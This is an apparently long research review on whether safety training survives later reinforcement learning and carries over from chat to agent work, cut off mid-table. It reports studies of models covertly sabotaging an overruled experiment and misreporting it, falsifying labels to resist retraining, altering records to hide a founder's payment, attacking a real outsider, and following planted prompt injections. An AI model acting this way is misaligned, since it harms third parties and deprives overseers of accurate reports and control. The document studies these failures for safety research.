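*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied rewards applied in separate stages. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools. Most requests are legitimate but carry a hidden risk. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Before Plaut's training, one model guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

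An evaluator model gave each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The evaluator's safety instructions listed possible risks for each task, and the agent never received this list. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness instructions, so that the helpfulness score measured only whether the agent had done what the user asked.

Plaut collected 3,888 attempts by 27 models, paired attempts where one scored clearly higher than the other, and used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the pairs. Plaut used two evaluators and tested each trained model with the one whose scores it hadn't trained on. All four models had already received safety training from their developers but scored poorly on these tasks, so Plaut gave them further safety training before testing whether helpfulness training would undo it.

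To measure how much survived, Plaut used

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only).

A persistence of 1 means the second stage did no damage to the first stage's gains, and 0 means it erased them. For example, if safety training alone produced a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone produced 1.5, a persistence of 0.84 would mean a score of 2.34 after both. When safety training came first, persistence averaged 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. In the reverse order, safety training nearly erased the gains in helpfulness, which had an average persistence of 0.11 at one setting of β and 0.04 at the other.

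However, the models became safer largely by becoming less helpful. Across all the training sequences, changes in helpfulness accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in safety, and the two moved in opposite directions. Training on both scores at once produced the same trade-off. An agent could do well on both measures by looking up the missing facts before acting, and some attempts in the training data scored highly on both. The models may have failed to learn this partly because the combined training had far fewer pairs, between 2,093 and 3,580, compared with more than 10,000 for each separate score.

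Plaut also couldn't rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. Across the attempts in the training data, helpfulness scores were almost unrelated to safety scores, so the more helpful attempts weren't less safe on the whole. The second stage therefore did little to train the models out of what they had learned in the first.

### Training on approval after safety training

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) took 11 chat models that had already received safety training from their developers and trained them further with a reward that some users would give for harmful answers. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The three settings, adapted from earlier experiments by Williams and colleagues on users' approval, were a therapy chatbot, a general assistant whose users were considering something harmful for the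 first time, and a chatbot that discussed politics.

A language model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and GRPO used that prediction as the reward. Half the users wanted encouragement or agreement even when it was bad for them, and the other half were more open to caution or other views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model behaved towards the first group than towards the second.

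In the therapy setting, larger models exploited vulnerable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. The correlation was positive in the other settings, at +0.81 for general advice and +0.72 for politics. A developer who tested only the therapy chatbot would have concluded that larger models were safer.

To find out why, the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy setting in three steps. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users changed little by itself. The results came close to those for therapy only when the researchers also removed differences in writing style, so that vulnerable users no longer sounded as if they wanted validation. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting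 subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

Safety training still mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models with only pretraining became highly exploitative in the therapy setting, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The researchers' explanation is that training can only reinforce answers the model produces, so if safety training makes harmful answers rare enough, later training seldom has any to reinforce.

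This gives less protection when a run samples more answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Each prompt here gets five answers, and about 0.5% of these groups would contain a harmful one. A whole run produced about 1,500 answers to users who would reward harm, so one or two of those would be harmful. In a commercial run with millions of attempts, the same model would produce thousands of harmful answers.

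Tests beforehand were poor predictors of exploitation. Three of the Qwen models started with no measurable exploitation, but the 4-billion-parameter one later became more exploitative than two smaller models. Of seven standard safety benchmarks, only one, which measured sycophancy, strongly predicted exploitation, and only for general advice. The users were simulated, and a second language model often disagreed with the one that supplied the reward, so these results are better evidence of how training can go wrong than of how often it does.

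### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what the later reward favoured. Earlier safety training seems to survive when later training doesn't reward the model for abandoning it. Shen designed tasks in which at least one violation earned more reward than the best permitted strategy, and violations became common. In Plaut's data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated, and most of the safety training survived. Eshuijs and colleagues simulated users who could be satisfied in harmless ways, such as by being asked questions, so the outcome depended on which answers a model tended to produce.

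The training method matters too. Plaut's models learned from a fixed set of attempts collected beforehand, so they couldn't discover new shortcuts during training and be rewarded for them. Shen's model made its own attempts during training. On nine of the request-limit tasks, it broke the limit in none of 36 attempts before training and in 32 of 36 afterwards. A model can learn a bad habit on one task and apply it to another where it used to behave well, which is a reason not to rely too much on the protection that Eshuijs and colleagues describe.

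Shen and Plaut disagree most about whether a model can improve on both measures. Shen's penalty produced a model that did more work than the original and broke fewer rules, while Plaut's combined training improved one measure only by worsening the other. Shen's penalty left the reward for permitted work unchanged, so the model could keep improving at the task within the rules. Plaut averaged two scores, so greater helpfulness could offset some lack of safety. Plaut also had little data. Either difference could explain the results, and no experiment has yet tested them separately.

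None of these studies restrained a task reward with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Shen's penalty came from written limits and an exact record, and Plaut's safety scores came from a rubric and a list of risks. The studies are good evidence that a second signal can restrain a task reward, but much weaker evidence that ordinary human feedback can provide that signal.

### The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026

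OpenAI announced changes to its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company would introduce alignment safeguards earlier in development. OpenAI described this as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the breach, according to the article. The technical report of 26 August gave more detail.

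OpenAI's most relevant commitment is to use alignment reward models across reinforcement learning to identify and discourage unsafe or misaligned behaviour during training. It also plans to apply these models to more kinds of task and more stages of training, and to make them better at detecting misconduct and more consistent in judging it. This would address the gap left when only a verifier scores a coding attempt. Wider coverage and greater sensitivity both raise d in the penalty calculation. OpenAI doesn't give the penalty's size or the false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't work out whether the expected penalty will outweigh the reward from shortcuts in its training tasks.

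OpenAI will also add pretraining material about destructive actions, unauthorised access and harm to third parties. In reinforcement learning, it will train models to be more honest about their actions and failures, and expand the training data that discourages agents from causing harm outside their task. It will also set thresholds for intervening during a run when misconduct appears. Shen's results suggest that the timing matters, because the penalty had a much larger effect on a model that hadn't yet learned the shortcut. OpenAI will extend its alignment tests to models it never releases, including those used as teachers for other models.

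OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The monitors alert staff, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This can stop a dangerous run, but a monitor that only raises an alarm doesn't change the reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs as part of its response.

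OpenAI describes the changes to reinforcement learning as "increasing the coverage of existing techniques", and so concedes that its earlier alignment training missed parts of the process where it was needed. It also admits that some runs had rewarded agents for misconduct. Together, these admissions are strong evidence that the conduct signals OpenAI already had weren't enough to correct its task rewards. The problem may not be limited to OpenAI, since Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also pointed to its reinforcement learning environments as a source of trouble.

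But OpenAI hasn't conceded that it trained without any reward signal for conduct, or that human feedback can't supply one. In the report, it doesn't identify which of the runs behind the July models used alignment reward models, or how much weight they had. The signal could have been absent from the relevant tasks, too insensitive to detect the misconduct, or too weak to outweigh the reward for success. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether the alignment reward models learn from people's choices between finished outputs or score an agent's actions against written rules. The latter would be explicit value supervision.

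Some critics think the plan is too narrow. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in his newsletter thezvi before the technical report came out, welcomed OpenAI's willingness to pause some development and spend heavily on safeguards, but objected that the company was still treating alignment as a practical engineering problem. The report goes beyond repairing individual environments, since OpenAI promises in it to score conduct throughout training. But it doesn't explain how OpenAI would distinguish a model that has learned to respect other people's systems from one that has learned what the new reward models can detect.

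## Whether training on conversations carries over to work as an agent

Most of the human comparisons that developers have described come from conversations, where raters read replies and never see a model use tools. If the good conduct a model learns there carries over to its work as an agent, ordinary RLHF could supervise agents without raters watching them work. Otherwise, a model could pass every safety test in conversation and still delete a colleague's files when working as an agent.

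In the most direct test of this carryover, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models misbehaved in simulated agent work that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

### Three explanations for Claude 4's misconduct

The researchers initially considered three explanations. Anthropic's alignment training might have accidentally rewarded misconduct. Training in other skills might have taught bad habits that spread. Or the alignment training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third explanation was largely correct, since nearly all the alignment data was chat-based RLHF without tools.

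Part of the evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved often when the scenario called the AI Claude, but significantly more often when it used another name. The researchers think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on people. The alignment training had shaped a character called Claude, and had less influence when the model was writing as a different character.

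If stories about AIs in the training data shape a model's conduct, different stories should change that conduct. The team trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of new fiction about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other test scenarios. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one given the same chat training without the stories.

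The team also compared four versions of a smaller model. One had learned only from general demonstrations, while the other three had first trained on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. All four were then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. Even the first version behaved better afterward, and the other three kept their advantage over it. If Anthropic's harmlessness training had been rewarding misconduct, more of it should have made the models behave worse.

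This result counts against the first explanation but barely tests the second, because the reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks and left out the coding and other task-completion training that might have taught bad habits. For the same reason, the finding that good conduct persists through reinforcement learning has been shown only for harmlessness tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because it went through Anthropic's full training with the new methods and never misbehaved in these tests. But Anthropic had also improved its training environments and rewards by then, so the new methods may not be the only reason.

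### Why examples with reasons worked better

Anthropic first tried training on dilemmas similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a language model, the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation much like the test. Selecting examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF gave even worse results.

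The researchers then changed how the examples were written by instructing Claude, as it generated its responses, to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly and within established rules, and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the model was trained only on the responses. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new set it more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice.

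| Training data | Tokens | Average misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether training on conversations improves a model's behaviour as an agent. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the grid without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to make human approval faster. The assistant has no tools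 and isn't tempted to do anything wrong itself. Even so, training on these conversations improved Claude's conduct as an agent as much as training on a dataset of test-like scenarios with 28 times as many tokens.

The advice data also led to the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. The test-like scenarios hardly improved conduct there.

Training on conversations about ethics substantially reduced misconduct only when the answers had been rewritten to fit the constitution better. Claude drafted each dilemma and improved its wording, then drafted an answer, reread it beside the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Without that final rewrite, misconduct after training was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out the improvements to the dilemmas gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result from the full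 process.

Training on conversations can therefore change what a model does as an agent, at least in these tests. But the training that succeeded differed from ordinary RLHF in method as well as subject. Claude wrote and revised the conversations against a written standard, and the model learned by imitating them, without any human choosing between answers. The results are better evidence for supervising values explicitly through conversations than for using human comparisons. Anthropic has also used the same kinds of prompts in reinforcement learning, with similar effects, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on imitation.

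### Documents, stories and unused tools

The advice data's success suggested that a model needs to learn the principles behind good conduct, so the team tried teaching the constitution itself. Claude wrote documents that discussed the constitution or described AIs that followed it, in the style of ordinary pretraining text such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some were critical of the constitution, because the team wanted a realistic range of opinion.

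Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from question-and-answer conversations with the same information. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

A model might also learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check, the researchers compared models trained on different mixtures of documents. Those that scored better on open-ended questions about values also tended to blackmail less, so the training had changed their behavior as well as what they could recite. However, both these models and Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

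The best mixture of constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% isn't directly comparable to the 22% in the table, because it covers only blackmail and the models had little other training. The rate fell as the team used more documents, up to 350 million tokens.

One set of about 12,000 stories narrated how a character thinks and feels while making a decision, including how it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the earlier documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

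They also made a simpler change to reinforcement learning. The original training prompts were mostly harmful requests in plain conversations. The team left the users' messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions. None of the tools was useful for the request. Mixing these prompts with the originals made conduct in the agent tests improve slightly but significantly faster. What a model learns from chat may therefore depend partly on superficial features, such as whether the prompt mentions tools. Because the instructions also changed, it isn't clear how much the tool descriptions contributed.

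Kutasov and colleagues don't believe any of this would stop a model from learning to reward-hack in environments that encourage it. A model could learn excellent principles from documents and advice, then go through millions of attempts in which rewriting a test earns full reward. They think the rewards themselves need to be consistent with the constitution. Their methods address how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover, which is a different problem from training that rewards misconduct.

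### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Other researchers have compared what models write with what they do in the same situation. The actions are tool calls, which are text that a program executes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model that, given a prompt designed to trick it, replied that it had to follow data protection rules. In the same response, it called tools to query clinical data and export a document, using settings it had been forbidden to use. A test based only on the reply would have counted this as a refusal.

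*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) examines the gap more systematically, with 2,304 prompts. It found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

The study also measured the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat. In four of five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. But in four of the models, restoring the signal corrected only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly by making the model call no tool. Many of the unsafe calls must therefore have another cause. This fits the Oxford study of search agents, in which the direction associated with harmful queries was almost unrelated to the one that governs refusal.

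Training a model to refuse in words can also affect its actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which refusal training carried over to the decision to use a tool in three combinations of model and training recipe, without worsening the model's behaviour on the harmless requests tested. Among other models, two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, and a third kept repeating the same tool-call text. The pilot had only one run of each, so it shows that transfer is possible but not how often to expect it.

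Agents can also be misled by content that someone else has planted in the material they read while working, a risk that a simple conversation doesn't involve. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk in five models acting as personal assistants with access to a user's files and email. The user's requests were harmless. Across 120 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the harmful action least often, in 40%, and GPT-5.1 most often, in 75%.

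Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or carried out a destructive action, but it disclosed private data in 65% of the cases designed to make it do so. Its overall failure rate also depended on the software connecting it to its tools. The rate was 40.0% in one framework and 48.6% in another, so the same training can produce different behavior in different products.

Wei and colleagues argue that a model's safety in chat does not establish its safety as an agent. Their results support this as practical advice but are weaker evidence about values. An assistant that follows a planted instruction may have been fooled about who was asking, which can happen even if its values are good. The main results also compare agents with one another, so they don't show how much worse each model behaves as an agent than in chat.

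### When a model's judgment varies between runs

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for misconduct that didn't depend on trickery by an outsider. They wrote simulated workplaces, ran leading models in them, and chose clear failures as case studies. In one scenario, the founder of a failed startup asks an assistant to help close the company. The files record a $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to tell investors how much they will receive until she approves the figure.

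In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors the unapproved figure before reading these records. After reading them, it drafted a reply to an investor that left out the payment, and later replaced the record of the payment with a vague entry at the founder's request. It refused only when he asked it to invent board approval for the payment. In another run, it recognised that the figure would mislead investors and refused to send it. In a third, it sent the notice, then reported the founder to the lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. The developers' published standards call for refusing or raising concerns in such cases, so GPT-5.5 broke them both by helping with the cover-up and by issuing unauthorised warnings.

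DeepSeek V4 altered or created records that could hide the founder's conduct in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The researchers warn against treating this as a ranking because they were searching for failures and often adjusted scenarios to suit particular models. A low rate may mean only that they didn't find the scenarios in which that model would fail.

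In two of the other case studies, models did act on a moral concern, but dishonestly. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a simulated experiment that it believed would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. After the team overruled it, the model secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the experiment had run normally. In 20 runs of the scenario, it intervened covertly in 11 and openly in eight.

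In the second study, Claude models labeled transcripts by whether an assistant had followed its instructions. The assistant had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when told that the "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7% when told that the "compliant" label would be used that way. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows that the expected consequences influenced the labels.

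A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, usually because it refused to choose. The researchers consider an open refusal acceptable but worry about false labels, particularly when developers use them to train other models.

These models had learned to care about surveillance and the treatment of AI systems, and that concern did carry over to their actions, where it overrode honesty towards the people they worked for. Training that teaches models which outcomes are good, without limiting how they may bring them about, could make this kind of failure more common.

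### What Claude Mythos 5 did and what it called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

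In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project managed by someone who had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). This incident was separate from the one involving PyPI.

During the run, the model described its target as a simulated person. If it sincerely believed this, the main problem was a factual mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the task in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the target and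 the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added an explicit order not to attack, and even then it continued in three of 25 replays. The model could evidently stop when told to, but the facts alone did not lead it to stop, even though it used them correctly when answering a question.

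Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

The models often didn't consider harm while they worked. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the target was real, it often relied on poor arguments. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June of that year.

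All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion let the model finish its task.

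That would fit task-completion training, which reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any false reasoning. But the researchers had no access to details of Mythos 5's training and call their evidence for this cause indirect. They also suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Asking the model about the target turns the task back into a conversation, the setting alignment training has covered best.

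Motivated reasoning could also weaken supervision of conduct. In a similar incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning justified what it was doing. A reward model that read the same reasoning could make the same mistake and reward the model for justifying its conduct.

To find out whether the incident was isolated, the researchers ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. The rate was 1% or lower for the three newer Claude models. Those three models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs, so their lower rates may not reflect real progress. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret,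 because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

A model's reasons for holding back also matter. Claude Opus 5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack harmful or outside the exercise, while Mythos 5 stopped mainly because of practical obstacles. Mythos 5 might therefore attack more often where the obstacles are smaller.

These results also limit what Anthropic's earlier success shows. By May 2026, the company had used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and it presumably used them on Mythos 5, released the following month. If so, methods that nearly eliminated blackmail in fictional dilemmas didn't prevent serious misconduct in a long technical task.

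### Whether pretraining already supplies the values

Mythos 5 could often recognise harm when asked about it, and Li's experiments with performance targets also found models that condemned their own conduct afterwards. These results fit a hopeful view of alignment, held by some researchers, that pretraining has already taught a language model most of what it needs to know about human values. The fiction in the training data even covers high-stakes situations that are rare in real life. On this view, human feedback only has to select a character that acts on this knowledge, which should take far less data than teaching it from scratch.

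People who hold this view tend to blame recent misconduct on task-completion training. Developers have assembled huge numbers of training environments in a hurry, and some of these environments reward cheating. In human writing, people who cheat often behave badly in other ways, so a model rewarded for cheating may adopt a worse character in general. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a narrow task led to misconduct in unrelated areas. If faulty environments are the main cause, developers mostly need to find and repair them.

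Anthropic's experiments support the idea that a small amount of training can draw on knowledge a model already has. Claude Sonnet 4's misconduct fell from 22% to about 1% after training on the advice dataset, which it had written itself. It could already write good advice when given the constitution and a chance to revise, and training made it act more consistently with that advice. Training on the stories also improved conduct in situations that weren't in them.

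The same experiments show why pretraining alone can't supply the values. Pretraining data contains stories about murderous machines as well as advice columns, so something has to select the better character. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to the model falling back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Anthropic's preference model selected poorly in these situations, and a language model that checked only for good actions did little better. The most effective data taught the reasons for an action, which suggests that selection needs a fairly detailed standard.

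Even if training selects a good character, that character may also not govern everything the model does. Mythos 5's answers to direct questions show that it had the relevant knowledge, but its actions followed the task. Repairing faulty environments would remove one cause of this but not all of them, since the Oxford search agents became less safe without any faulty tasks.

Another objection is that the selecting signal has to generalise too. Developers can train a model to use its idea of good conduct in thousands of small decisions, but they can't safely rehearse decisions that affect the whole world. Training might produce good habits for familiar cases without ensuring that the model uses the same values when the stakes are much higher. The effect of training on the advice data carried over from conversations to simulated agent work. This is a substantial step, but the tests were short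 fictional dilemmas in which the unethical choice was fairly obvious. In a long task, a model may make hundreds of technical decisions before one of them harms somebody, and it has to recognise that decision in order to apply its values to it.

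## Scoring behaviour against written principles

Explicit value supervision scores an AI system's behaviour against a document of written principles. Anthropic first tried this at scale in 2022, as a replacement for part of RLHF. The advice that most improved Claude's conduct as an agent had first been rewritten to fit such a document.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early assistant had learned about harm from tens of thousands of human comparisons. Nobody could read that many comparisons and summarise the standard behind them, and training on them had led the assistant to dodge sensitive questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with short lists of principles, 16 for each of two training stages.

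The first stage produces demonstrations. It starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so the model usually goes along with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The team then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the model advises against the idea. The team ran this cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

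The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated complaints, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when they revised without writing a critique first. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

The second stage follows RLHF, except that some of the labels come from a model instead of people. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers and one principle, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and its probabilities for the two answers become the label. The team fitted a preference model to about 183,000 of these comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the fine-tuned model.

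A human choice gives a label of 0 or 1, but a feedback model can give 0.8. If q is its probability for answer A, the reward model's loss becomes

loss = −q log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − q) log P(B preferred to A).

The training loss is smallest when A scores log(q / (1 − q)) points higher than B, which is 1.39 for q = 0.8. Letting the feedback model reason before choosing made its choices more accurate on test questions, but it then assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and policies trained on such labels gave extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the gap to at most 0.41.

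Crowd workers judged the finished assistant less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF assistants at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the workers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasion, whereas the raters whose choices trained the older assistant were not. The experiment shows that a few sentences can replace a large set of human labels about harm, but not that raters with better instructions would have done worse.

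Too much training also led to overoptimisation, in which the assistant became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. The team reworded some principles to discourage overreactive or accusatory answers, which seemed to help. If people had supplied the labels, this change would have required new comparisons.

### Training a model to recall the rules

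In Constitutional AI, the policy trains on revised answers and scores but never on the principles themselves, so it has to infer them from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of its written principles.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had helpfulness training but no safety training. It adds the relevant part of its safety specification to the model's instructions and collects the model's reasoning and answers to a set of prompts. A reward model with access to the specification filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the rules without being given them. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model then improves how the model applies the rules. People write the specification but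 don't have to write or label any answers.

In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a coded request for ways to take payments for a pornographic website without the police finding out, and asks for a reply that doesn't reveal the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, recalls a rule against facilitating wrongdoing and identifies the coding as a trick. It then refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and also handled harmless requests well. But o1 could reason at length before answering and the other three were not built to, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the rules. Most of the test requests were also suspect from the start. When harm arises midway through an ordinary task, being able to recall a rule helps only if the model stops to consider whether one applies, and models often didn't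 do this in the replays of the July hacking test.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

The rules in that 2024 method were internal safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic now also publish longer documents about how their models should behave in general.

OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec's core is a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority. Users and developers can override defaults but not hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. For example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" will normally get one despite a general policy against abuse. Under the Spec, models doing agentic work should minimise irreversible actions, keep side effects in proportion to the task and avoid unpleasant surprises. An agent that followed this guidance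 would not delete a colleague's unfinished file to make a test pass.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation of the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), says that minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people it affects. If a landlord asks for a letter that affects a tenant, the values as written cover the tenant as well as the landlord.

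OpenAI reveals less about how its *Model Spec* (2025) enters training. It states that OpenAI trains its models to align to the document's principles, but that its production models don't yet fully reflect them. In the 2026 account, OpenAI gives four reasons for this gap. Training can lag behind changes to the text. It can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. It can't cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI adds that different parts of the Spec need different training methods. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that after the October update, OpenAI was exploring new methods to help models internalise the principles.

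Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude has a wider purpose than the 2022 lists of the same name, which gave a judge one-sentence criteria for choosing between answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes the current constitution as a values document that sits above the rest of Claude's training and emphasises helping the model understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used the constitution as a standard for rewriting Claude's answers and also trained Claude on documents about it.

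### Teaching the reasons before the examples

OpenAI's document leans more on rules, while Anthropic's leans more on values and judgment. For years, people debated the choice between these approaches mostly on philosophical grounds. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested it experimentally in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on invented documents that discuss a specification.

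An experiment with two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed why it might help to train a model on documents that explain a behaviour before training it on the behaviour itself. One copy trained on documents that attributed a set of opinions about cheese to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same opinions to a liking for American things. Both then trained on the same chats, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The first copy went on to favour cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. A rater's choice of a short, honest answer is similarly ambiguous, because the rater may have preferred it for its brevity or its honesty. The experiment shows that documents about the reason can determine which lesson a model draws.

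The main test placed models in a company as email agents. Each agent discovered that it might be replaced, and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained why fear of termination distorts judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations that followed were conversations with a single reply and no tools.

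| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
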